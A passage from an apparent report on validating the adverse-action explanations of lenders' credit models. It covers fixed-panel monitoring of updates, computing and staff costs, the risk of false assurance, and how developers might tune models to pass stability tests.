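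A lender can check whether an update changes its explanations by keeping a fixed panel of, say, 1,000 refused applicants and explaining their refusals again for each update. Since the records stay the same, any new reason must come from the model, the explanation tool or its settings. The lender compares the share of applicants whose major reasons change with the share found in the retraining test before approval. If retraining usually changes a major reason for 3 percent of applicants and an update changes it for 12 percent, someone should investigate before the update goes live. The panel will gradually stop resembling current applicants, so the lender needs to add new cases periodically while keeping the old ones long enough to compare.

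Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC's examiners may consider whether monitoring covers rare but harmful events as well as average performance. For the reasons given in a lender's letters, the event to look for is a reversed direction, which the lender can find by comparing every outgoing letter with the attributions. Complaints and corrected records also help because they add new errors to the log that the next test will draw from.

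### Cost, false assurance and tuning to the test

Computing time depends mostly on the explanation tool. Văduva and colleagues report that CIES takes 0.01 to 0.10 seconds per case with exact SHAP values for trees, so 3,000 applicants would take five minutes at most. With a neural network and a tool that needs ten seconds per explanation, as in Hwang and colleagues' experiment, explaining 3,000 records and 20 altered copies of each would take a week on one graphics processor. A lender could cut that to less than a day by using only one altered copy per person.

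Staff time probably costs more, since someone has to build the log of errors, examine failures and review individual cases. Late failures are especially expensive. FinRegLab reports that many banks let validators comment during development, because a serious finding at the end can force developers to redo much of their work. The whole procedure may not be worthwhile for a small lender. It could avoid most of these tests by using a scorecard, and that saving is one of the better arguments for a simple model.

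A pass could also do harm by making people trust the reasons too much. The agencies acknowledge in the April guidance that considerable risk can remain even after rigorous validation. The danger of too much trust is a strong objection to giving managers a single "credibility" score, which they could easily take to mean that the reasons are true. It is a weaker objection to a narrow claim shown next to a list of what nobody tested. An employer can also add an expiry date, so that an approval given in January doesn't cover the model in use in April. A busy manager may still read only the word "passed", so the employer's rule removes unreliable reasons from the report instead of labelling them.

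Developers who know the test can also tune the system to pass it. The crudest way is to make the reasons too broad to change. A system that always gives "credit history" as the reason would pass every stability test, but its letters would breach the requirement for specific reasons, and applicants would learn nothing from them. Averaging explanations over similar records is harder to spot because the reasons still look sensible. FinRegLab's substitution test can catch some of these cases, but developers can tune the system to pass that test too.

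Repeated attempts raise the chance that a model passes by luck, even when nobody intends to cheat. A model whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has about a 5 percent chance of passing. If developers submit 20 such models, each tested on a new sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. Validators should record every attempt and keep the test cases and some of the error types hidden from the developers. When a version passes, they should test it again on applicants whose data nobody has used before.
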